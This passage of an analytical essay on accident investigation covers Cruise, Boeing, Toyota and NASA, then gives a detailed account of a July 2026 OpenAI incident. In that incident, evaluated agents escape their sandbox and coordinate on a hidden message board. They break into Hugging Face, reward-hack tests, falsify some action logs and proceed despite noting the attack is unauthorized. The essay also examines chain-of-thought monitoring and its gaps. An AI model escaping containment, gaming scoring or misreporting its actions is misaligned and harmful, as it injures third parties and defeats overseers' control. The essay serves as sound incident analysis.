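Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of what Cruise owed them. But it found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It reasoned that nobody trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would have sent the full video to NHTSA within hours and shown it to city officials that afternoon. This is a good argument against a company-wide plan, but a weaker defence of individuals who noticed that a regulator had missed the dragging and were relieved.

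The law firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It did not interview the regulators, so it heard only from Cruise's side about the disputed DMV meeting. A forensic examination could not determine which video Cruise had played there, but one Cruise employee who attended recalled, as the DMV did, that it was not the full one. Some of the people who had been at the scene or monitored the car remotely declined to talk or did not reply, several of them after Cruise had laid them off.

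Cruise's choice of questions was a more serious limit. It asked Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and Exponent to examine the technical cause. Both reports explicitly exclude Cruise's wider safety processes, so neither explains why Cruise released a car that could misjudge where it had hit someone and then drive on, or who had tested that response. An independent safety board would have been free to pursue these organizational causes of the dragging itself.

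The consequences for Cruise were still severe. The DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise recalled the driving systems in all 950 of its vehicles. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The fines were small by comparison, at $112,500 to the state commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024, Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

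That admission goes beyond what Quinn Emanuel was willing to find ten months earlier. Companies sometimes admit things to settle a case, so the admission does not prove that the law firm was wrong about each employee. But anyone who read only the commissioned report would have had a milder view of the company's conduct. The report was still harsh enough to surprise people in the industry. The software engineer Luu thought the behaviour it condemned would be normal at most technology companies, and was probably more open than the behaviour at many.

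### Concealment, omission and scattered knowledge

A regulator that learns of a gap in a company's account can't tell from the gap alone why it exists. Someone may have hidden a fact on purpose, or known it and failed to pass it on because of bad judgement or a narrow reading of the rules. Or different people may have known parts of it that nobody had put together.

Cruise's account of the accident failed in three ways within a day. For the first few hours, its knowledge was scattered. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, and remote operators had apparently seen the car move, but nobody in charge had asked them. Cruise's chief legal officer said he went into the DMV meeting still unaware that the car had dragged the victim. In the briefings, people who did know disclosed only part of what had happened. The statement to reporters comes closest to concealment, because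 staff repeated it after they knew it was false.

Boeing's case is harder to classify. Its employees deliberately chose a description of MCAS that would attract less attention, although MCAS was related to the speed trim function. If the pilot who asked to remove MCAS from the manual had not yet heard about its redesign, his request may have resulted from knowledge being scattered within the company. Once he knew, not telling the FAA's training specialists was at least incomplete disclosure. Prosecutors called it fraud, and Boeing accepted that description, but the jury at the pilot's trial did not convict him.

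Each kind of gap needs a different remedy. Fines and prosecutions can deter concealment. A legal duty to volunteer information, like the one Congress created in 2020, makes it harder to justify staying silent until someone asks. Neither helps much with scattered knowledge, because a company cannot disclose what nobody there has worked out. Someone inside has to be responsible for piecing it together, or outsiders need access to the evidence. San Francisco's officials, who had no more expertise in driverless cars than NHTSA or the DMV, noticed the second movement because the video played properly and they asked to see it again. The need for internal responsibility or outside access applies equally to AI developers that write and assess their own safety frameworks.

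## What comparing accidents can prove

Many accident reports describe ignored warnings, tight budgets and incomplete disclosure. Organizations that build unsafe automation may tend to fail in the same ways, but some of the similarity could arise because people mostly investigate cases that ended badly and choose which facts to report. A few researchers have compared accidents more systematically, and their work gives a better idea of how much these similarities prove.

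### Shared factors, deaths and published studies

In 2004, Leveson compared five spacecraft accidents. Ariane 5, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander were lost. Controllers lost contact with SOHO, a solar observatory, for four months after the operations team changed its procedures, partly to cut costs. A Titan rocket left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit in April 1999. In all five accidents, Leveson found complacency about software, responsibility divided so widely that nobody saw the whole, and information that never reached the people who needed it.

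In the Titan case, for example, an engineer had entered a wrong constant, so the guidance software reported a roll rate of zero. A rocket on the launch pad turns with the Earth, so a reading of zero was a sign of trouble. A guidance engineer at the launch site noticed it, left a voicemail for Lockheed Martin's engineers in Denver and emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday. The Denver engineers called the supervisor after he returned, but he could not find the email at first, and they never spoke to her. Another company was supposed to verify the software independently, but it had tested default values instead of the ones loaded for the flight.

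The similarities are real, but the five accidents are weaker evidence than five independent cases would be. Lockheed Martin and NASA each worked on three of them, and the two Mars spacecraft belonged to one project. Leveson also concedes that the Ariane report contains almost nothing about organization, so for some of the shared factors she has four documented cases and a guess about the fifth.

In *Computer-Related Accidental Death* (1994), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie used reports of accidents worldwide to count about 1,100 computer-related deaths up to the end of 1992, give or take 1,000. He attributed more than 90 percent of them to problems in how people and computers interacted, about 4 percent to physical faults such as electrical interference, and about 3 percent to software error.

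That 3 percent is 30 people, of whom 28 died at Dhahran. One more accident of that size would have nearly doubled the share. Dhahran is also a doubtful example of deaths from code alone, because the Army knew of the fault and had already written a correction. MacKenzie's conclusion that design faults alone seldom kill anyone is probably right, but his percentages depend too heavily on single accidents to support much else, and he considered his data inadequate.

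Better data are still scarce. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) attributes only "a tiny proportion" of software failures to coding errors, except for security flaws, which mostly are coding errors. It attributes most other failures to problems with requirements and poor design for human users. But it gives no count, and it describes a pervasive lack of evidence about how often software fails. Its best figures are for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration traced 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software, and 192 of those to defects that programmers introduced while changing software already in use. An earlier audit, which the report also cites, found that only about 1 percent of device failures were reported to the agency. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (2024)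 still found very little literature on how real-time flight software goes wrong.

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) took a third approach in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, comparing published studies. They searched four databases, found 147 papers and kept 33, which covered industries including healthcare, oil, rail and aviation. They identified seven components of normalization of deviance, including production pressure, leadership and the absence of bad consequences. All seven appeared in each main group of industries, though unevenly. Eight of nine papers on energy and process industries discussed people growing used to risk, but only three of 14 on healthcare did.

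The review shows that specialists in many industries recognize normalization of deviance, but it can't show how often the pattern occurs or leads to an accident. The search used that phrase and close variants, so it mostly found authors who already considered the idea useful. One person coded the texts, and most of the papers reported no new data.

### Knowing how it ended

In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known. Participants read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, gave a Gurkha victory a 38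 percent chance, compared with 21 percent among those who did not know the result. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the bias persisted.

Accident investigators are in the position of the people who knew, as the House committee was when it read Boeing's emails about MCAS.

Written records reduce hindsight bias but don't eliminate it. Investigators can check whether the author of an email called a problem dangerous at the time, without relying on anyone's memory. But they already know which system failed when they choose which emails to quote. In a stricter test, reviewers would try to identify the dangerous decisions in records from several projects without knowing which projects had failed.

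Counts made before an accident avoid some of this difficulty. Sedlar and colleagues describe research by Dillon and others, who tracked the anomalies that NASA recorded on space shuttle flights. The numbers fell in the years before both the *Challenger* and *Columbia* disasters. Dillon's team thinks engineers had probably stopped reporting familiar problems, but the numbers could also have fallen because engineers were fixing them. The first explanation fits at least the foam that struck *Columbia*. Foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded its importance a few months before *Columbia*'s last flight.

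### Finding what the theory predicts

Investigators also have a theory of how accidents happen, which guides the questions they ask. In 2009, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel studied eight Swedish investigation manuals and summed up the danger in their title, *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* likewise treats choosing the events in a causal chain as subjective. In the dispute over Ariane 5, for example, advocates of contracts and advocates of provable system design each concluded that their own method would have saved the rocket.

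Researchers have used the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to support two theories. A relief valve stuck open, and confusing instruments led operators to misread what was happening. Perrow used the accident as his model of one that complexity makes inevitable. Barkett and colleagues present it as an example of normalization of deviance, because staff had for years handled small anomalies with informal workarounds. They call the two readings complementary, and they may be right. But if one accident can support both theories this easily, it is a weak test of either.

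A finding is better supported when investigators with different purposes agree on it. A House committee, the Transportation Department's Inspector General and an international panel all concluded that the FAA had not properly understood MCAS. They were not fully independent, because they drew on many of the same records, but the Inspector General and the foreign regulators on the panel did not have the House Democrats' political reasons for reaching that conclusion.

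### Toyota's throttle software

Toyota is a harder case than any of these, because two expert teams examined the company's software and it is still unclear whether a software fault caused any crash. After many complaints that Toyotas had accelerated on their own, NHTSA asked NASA to study the electronic throttle, in which software controls how far the engine's air valve opens. NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code. In February 2011, they reported no evidence that an electronic fault had caused the wide-open throttles drivers described, but cautioned that this did not prove such a fault impossible. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, left out this caution and announced that electronics were not to blame. NHTSA blamed floor mats that trapped the accelerator, accelerators that stuck, and drivers who pressed the wrong pedal.

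Jean Bookout was unable to stop her 2005 Camry as she left a highway in 2007, and the crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer working for the plaintiffs, spent many months reading Toyota's code with his colleagues. He told an Oklahoma jury in October 2013 that corrupting a single bit of memory could stop one of the program's tasks and leave the throttle open. Several of the checks meant to catch such a failure ran inside the same task, so they would stop with it. He also said that NASA had wrongly believed the car's memory could detect and correct such errors. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jurors could decide on punitive damages.

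The two findings conflict less than the headlines did, because NASA looked for evidence that the software had caused the reported events, while Barr looked for ways it could. Barr's team deliberately disabled software tasks in real cars, which showed what happens when a task fails but not how often that happens on the road. A corrupted bit leaves no trace, so nobody could show that one had occurred in Bookout's car. Skid marks suggested that she had pulled the parking brake, which makes it clear she was trying to stop, but a driver pressing the wrong pedal by mistake might do the same.

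In March 2014, Toyota admitted misleading customers about the floor mats and sticking pedals, and agreed to pay $1.2 billion. The admission is strong evidence of how the company treated reports of danger. It is not evidence about the software, though people who already suspected the software might be tempted to treat it that way. If Barr read the code correctly, his testimony establishes that Toyota built a safety-critical system without an adequate independent safeguard. The claim that this weakness caused a particular death rests on a civil jury's view of what was more likely than not.

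### The organizations that had no accident

In my view of the evidence so far, hindsight is a manageable problem.

The lack of a comparison group is more serious. Suppose 10 of 1,000 projects end in an accident, and 9 of those 10 were under severe schedule pressure. To tell whether accidents were more common under severe pressure, we would need to know how many of the other 990 projects were also under it, but nobody investigated those.

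| Projects under pressure | Accident rate under pressure | Accident rate without pressure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 | 9 in 900, or 1 percent | 1 in 100, or 1 percent | 1 |
| 300 of 1,000 | 9 in 300, or 3 percent | 1 in 700, or 0.14 percent | 21 |

The accident reports would be identical in both rows. In the first row, the risk is the same with or without pressure, while in the second it is 21 times as high with pressure.

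NASA and its contractor made this mistake the night before the *Challenger* launch, when they discussed whether cold weather damaged the rubber seals. They looked only at earlier flights with seal damage, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission later added the flights without damage, which made the connection with temperature obvious. Seals had shown damage on only three of 20 flights at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or above, but on all four flights at 63 degrees or below.

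Such comparisons are possible for software too. Leveson cites a study by Lutz of 387 errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz compared the errors that could have endangered the spacecraft with the rest. The dangerous ones came most often from gaps in the written requirements and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. The study covered only two spacecraft, but it supports Leveson's emphasis on requirements better than another list of disasters would. The nearest equivalent for organizations is the comparison NASA made after the Mars losses between failed and successful missions, which covered only six missions.

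### Perrow and the high-reliability researchers

Perrow's theory implies that careful management can't fully make up for a badly chosen system. His warning that safety devices can add risk has some support. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with a duplicated control system, all the software problems came from the part that managed the duplication rather than from the simpler control software.

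From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley studied organizations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier's deck, even the most junior sailor who saw a danger could halt flight operations. According to Kroll and colleagues' summary, this research found that staff in these organizations treat small irregularities as information, check one another's work, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to punish someone.

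The high-reliability studies supply some of the missing successes, but they have the opposite selection problem. The researchers chose organizations with good records, and a good record can be luck. A system with a 1 percent chance of disaster each year has an 82 percent chance of going 20 years without one. Scott Sagan examined one such record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear on a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to signal nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan had expected the high-reliability account to fit, but his conclusions were closer to Perrow's.

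A failure at an air traffic control centre in Palmdale, California, offers some evidence for each side. On 14 September 2004, a countdown timer in the software reached zero and cut off voice contact between controllers and aircraft. The backup failed within a minute of starting. According to the National Research Council, aircraft came too close to one another at least five times, and only their onboard collision-warning systems prevented a crash. Those systems saved hundreds of people, but the same type of system has also played a part in at least one near miss.

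Leveson and Dulac (2009) add an engineering approach to these two schools. Leveson's view, which Kroll and colleagues adopt, is that an added control reduces risk if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep the two consistent. Removing the hazard is better still, because it lowers both risk and complexity. This position seems the most useful, because it replaces a dispute about whether accidents are inevitable with a question engineers can ask about each safeguard. But it depends on a good model of the system, which the designers in most of these accidents lacked.

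### Two arguments about AI

Barkett and colleagues apply the accident literature to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They identify four mechanisms in past disasters and look for each in AI.

| Mechanism | Example from an accident | What they point to in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Before *Challenger*, engineers had to prove the launch unsafe | Competition between companies, and between the US and China |
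| False assurance from past success | Shuttles kept returning with damaged seals | Good test scores and releases without visible disaster |
| Structural secrecy | At Three Mile Island, knowledge of anomalies did not reach those who could act | Safety researchers who resigned and said products came first |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's checking | Companies that write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

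The facts in the last row are the firmest because the policies are public, but the word "erosion" doesn't quite fit, since the oversight never existed. The testimony in the third row comes from people unhappy enough to leave. Barkett and colleagues also cite Sedlar's review as evidence that the mechanisms occur in any organization managing risk under competition, but a review of papers about normalization of deviance can't establish that.

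The paper acknowledges its main weakness, which is that its three accidents were chosen for the quality of their records. According to the paper, the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. Resignations and rewritten safety policies are consistent with normalization of deviance, but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions, and "consistency is not proof". The paper also notes that AI developers employ large safety teams and discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

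They propose using public documents to test whether companies are drifting or learning. Researchers would collect every version of each company's safety policy, code each change as stricter or more permissive, and place the changes on a timeline with safety findings and competitive events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities should become stricter or more precise. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow rivals' moves, the wording should loosen, and clauses that let a company adjust to its competitors should become entrenched.

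The result of this test could count against either side, but the test will be hard to run well. A rival's new model creates competitive pressure and often provides safety information too, so the most useful revisions are those that follow competitive pressure without new safety information, or the reverse. A looser rule may be justified if the old one guarded against a danger that turned out to be small. The people classifying the revisions should not know which company wrote them or what had just happened, because they may otherwise see what they expect. There are also few companies and few revisions, and a company can apply a policy less strictly without changing it.

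Kroll and colleagues start from system safety, Leveson's engineering tradition. They list six "unlearned lessons": poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rush, suppression of bad news, the belief that safe parts make a safe system, and pushing responsibility onto operators and users. Their example of suppressed bad news is Silicon Valley Bank, which changed the assumptions in its risk model after a stress test showed that rising interest rates would endanger it. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose and it sold bonds at a loss.

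Their main argument about AI, part of the fifth lesson, is that a model's score on a safety benchmark describes one component, while harm depends on who uses the model, for what, and with what checks. They cite a healthcare program that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Its developers had been concerned about bias, but it still underestimated the needs of Black patients. American health services spend less on them than on other patients with the same conditions, so predicting costs more accurately would not have helped.

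Kroll and colleagues also reject the study of risk from hypothetical future AI, which they think distracts from harm that existing systems do to people now. Their concern about attention is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with system safety, whose central method is to look for hazards before anyone is hurt. Some risks that would have counted as speculative a few years earlier have also since occurred. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and broke into another company's systems. Kroll and colleagues' insistence on studying the whole organization applies as well to that incident as to a hospital.

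In both papers, one of them by Barkett and colleagues, each accident was chosen because earlier research had found the factor in question there. The papers are therefore more useful as lists of things to look for than as evidence that AI developers will fail.

### When a pattern recurs

None of these objections makes comparison worthless, but they do rule out counting resemblances. A claim that an organizational cause recurs should rest on at least two separate cases, each meeting four conditions:

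1. Records from the time document a decision, such as cancelling a test or leaving out a safeguard.
2. Someone in the organization had a warning of the hazard before the loss.
3. There is a plausible causal link, so that a different decision would probably have prevented the loss or reduced it.
4. Someone has considered a rival explanation, and the evidence fits it less well.

The first two conditions limit hindsight bias because they depend on what people wrote and knew before the accident. The fourth reduces the risk of favouring a preferred theory. None of the conditions replaces a comparison group, so a pattern can meet them all and still be common among organizations that never have an accident.

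Toyota's software does not meet the third and fourth conditions. Barr's account of the crash is possible, but the public evidence fits a driver's misplaced foot about as well.

Dhahran and Palmdale together pass this test. The FAA knew about the timer at Palmdale, was already distributing a correction, and had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days until it arrived, but they did not. The Army also knew of the Patriot's clock fault and sent crews only a vague message while its correction was on the way. In both cases a restart would have cleared the fault. The vague message is another possible explanation for the failure at Dhahran, but not for the one at Palmdale, where the interval was explicit. Both organizations decided to leave a known fault in service and rely on people to work around it by hand. How often that works is unknown, because nobody has reason to investigate a centre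 that restarts its computers on time.

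## OpenAI's account of its July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen models get around the same restrictions in May and June. OpenAI later published an account of these warnings with their dates, which makes the incident easier to compare with the older accidents than most AI examples are. But OpenAI is the source of nearly everything outsiders know about its internal decisions.

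### What the models did

The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to obtain a hidden answer. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. The models worked as agents, which take many actions on their own to complete a task. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. The isolation failed because agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software packages.

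From 11 to 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, collected credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Nobody had told them to do this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the model-testing organization METR with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

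### Who knew what, and when

The technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published the same day, give the following sequence.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs exchange messages and reach the internet | An internal team sees examples of both |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the research network | Responders find the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
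| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings down the shared service | Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations | The leaders who handled the outage do not know about the message board |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Apparently nobody notices |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody notices |
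| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's network | A security alert leads staff to stop the runs |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible | Staff had made the connection on 20 July |

On 27 June, responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognized that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. By the time of the outage eight days later, at least two groups in the company had seen the message board, but OpenAI says it was "not apparent" to the leaders who responded to the outage.

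The staff on call in June misjudged the evidence rather than dismissing it, as the Therac-25's manufacturer had. Their mistake was more like that of the Patriot Project Office, which had accurate data about the clock drift but misjudged what it meant. Their advice is easier to understand without hindsight, because an evaluation that asks models to hack will naturally set off security alerts, and this alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. But agents that were supposed to be isolated were sharing a message board, which showed that the isolation had failed, whatever the task.

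OpenAI's staff responded to the outage quickly and competently, but their repair was limited. Within about two days, they took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the flaw they had found, and reported it to the service's developer. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board. Agents then found another flaw and were back on the internet within a day of the restart. The *Columbia* investigators had warned about repairs that fix the broken part and change little else. In this case, staff fixed the software, but the models still tended to look for ways onto the internet.

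Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but that the company did not know which model was involved. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Its alert two days later came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, not from anything they had done to Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role. The companies made the connection when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and Hugging Face recognized two of them.

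### Why the models cheated

Flaws in the shared service were the immediate cause of the incident. OpenAI says so many agents were looking for flaws there partly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by receiving rewards for successful work. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received the reward. Earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend is called reward hacking.

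OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more as training went on. This is consistent with rewards having taught the behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had compared the run with a similar one in which cheating earned no reward.

The evaluation gave the agents another reason to cheat, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with more capacity for reasoning were also more likely to find the board, so part of the difference may come from stuck agents working longer.

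Some of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. But only 22 percent had never been solved by any model, perhaps because OpenAI's scoring program accepted a correct answer without checking how the agent had obtained it.

The agents did not know this. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. In its first public statement, OpenAI had said the agents were after the solutions. If METR and Redwood are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' motive.

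### Why the runs continued

OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, which could have revealed what the agents were doing. In this method, a monitor, usually another AI model, reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and looks for unwanted behaviour. OpenAI monitored many training runs of its most capable models and most of its internal use of coding agents this way, but not these evaluations. The technical report says that monitoring had historically concentrated on coding rather than research, which does not explain why the evaluations were left out. A monitor that only reads and raises alerts would not have changed the scores, whereas filters that block hacking would have spoiled a test of hacking ability.

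OpenAI had also left out protections that make its public products behave better. After the incident, it tested how often a model compromised the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to leave out some of these protections, because it wanted to know what a model could do without them, but their absence made the isolation more important.

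It is less clear why knowledge of the message board did not spread. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Researchers may have seen the May observation as an oddity of training, and security staff may have seen the June alert as a by-product of a hacking test. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy would fit this well, but the cause could also have been an overloaded team that had seen many harmless alerts.

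It is also unclear who had the authority to stop the runs. The on-call staff only "advised" on 27 June, which suggests that the decision belonged to someone else. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, so the old rules were presumably unclear. It lists the repairs it made before the restart on 7 July, but not who approved the restart or why. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether schedule pressure played a part, and a short interruption is not evidence that it did.

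The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened that month if OpenAI had kept its cybersecurity evaluations off until someone had explained the message board. Stopping the run on 27 June would not have been enough alone, because the intrusion came from later runs. The flaws the agents used were new, so the main rival explanation is that the escape was bad luck, but agents had already reached the internet through the same service in May.

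### Whether monitoring would have prevented it

OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running in July. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Some noted that attacking another company was probably unauthorized and then carried on.

But OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident it had already studied and used to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use the monitor as it stood in early July, or a different incident. The estimate also does not cover how often the monitor would page staff for false alarms, which affects how seriously they would take a page.

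A day's notice is also less than OpenAI already had. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach, and responders understood it well enough to find the message board. The estimate shows that monitoring would have provided another warning, but not that anyone would have acted on it.

The two reports published on 26 August also seem to disagree about the records a monitor would read. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors ultimately receive. METR and Redwood found falsified records of actions in about 7 percent of the agent transcripts they examined. All of these cases were small and obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was still readable. The two statements may refer to different logs, and whether they do matters for any monitor that relies on recorded actions.

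### How well the incident was investigated

There are three main published accounts, and they cover different questions.

| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do from 7 to 13 July? | Yes | Yes | Mainly in its own systems |
| How did training encourage the behaviour? | Yes | Outside their remit | No |
| Why did staff let the runs continue? | Partly; review still under way in August | Outside their remit | No |
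| Are the remedies adequate? | Its own assessment | Outside their remit | No |

Hugging Face's account is the one most independent of OpenAI, because Hugging Face began collecting evidence before it knew who was responsible. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes the company's 27 July report, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions. The actions ended on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access. The timeline supports OpenAI's dates for the attack, but Hugging Face could not see what people at OpenAI knew.

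The METR and Redwood study resembles the law firm's inquiry at Cruise in that the company under investigation agreed to the questions and set the dates. OpenAI formally allowed METR and Redwood to examine events from 26 June, but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They could not examine safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

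OpenAI also helped more than these terms required. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simpler search. They think this covered a little over 90 percent of what agents did on the message board. They could not run the research model themselves.

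There was too much material for the three researchers to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyze it. They found errors in its work and say they cannot rule out that it gave a misleading picture. American air accident investigators don't let the manufacturer analyze the evidence, but here a product of the company under investigation did much of the analysis. The researchers say they had little choice in the time available.

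OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the study. METR and Redwood state that, except where they note it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. The admission makes the rest of the study more credible, but it also shows why an investigator should not depend on the goodwill of the company it investigates.

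Critics focused on what OpenAI's own report left out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that it omitted the instructions given to the agents. METR and Redwood partly fill this gap by reporting that the instructions required agents to use only the intended flaw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contained almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. OpenAI's accompanying post does quote the models. The employees' reasoning is the more serious omission, because it would show why they let the evaluation continue in June and restarted testing in July.

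In the technical report, OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded to the early signs. It says there that these signs "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the post it says they "should have". OpenAI accepts more blame in the post, but it doesn't give readers the evidence to judge either statement. Its admissions about May and June are still the most credible part of its account, since it had strong reasons to leave them out.

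No official body had investigated the incident as a safety board investigates a plane crash. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. These officials can demand emails that METR and Redwood could not, but they will be looking for violations of the law. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study the training data (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). That access would help explain the models' behaviour, but investigators would also need to interview the people who made the decisions to explain the company's behaviour.

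### What OpenAI found later

OpenAI's description of the incident changed as it learned more. In its 21 July statement, whose heading described a partnership with Hugging Face to address a "security incident", OpenAI (2026) stressed the models' hacking ability and did not mention the earlier warnings. Fortune (2026) reported that two days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. By September, OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the event mainly as a security issue. It now attributed the intrusion to models that resorted to unacceptable strategies when tasks were hard.

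The wider interpretation led OpenAI to expand its search. In late July, it had reported a few cases in which models used other people's exposed credentials. By late September, it had notified dozens of outside organizations about unwanted activity during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some models had bypassed access controls, while others had only posted unwanted material on websites. OpenAI had also found 53 cases in which agents uploaded user-supplied images to image-hosting sites at unlisted addresses, and it was working with the sites to remove them.

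In August, OpenAI had said the July incident did not affect customer data. The images came to light in a broader review of its research, so they do not necessarily contradict that statement, but they make it less reassuring. OpenAI still considered the attack on Hugging Face the most severe case it had found. It was searching older records month by month, so the number of known cases could grow even if the models had stopped misbehaving.

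### The remedies

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule reverses the burden of proof that caused trouble in the Mars and *Challenger* cases, where work continued until someone could show it was unsafe. It would also have changed the outcome on 27 June if the alert had counted as severe, because responders had established that the activity was real and would have had to stop the run. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how OpenAI classifies alerts, and in August it was still developing the framework for that.

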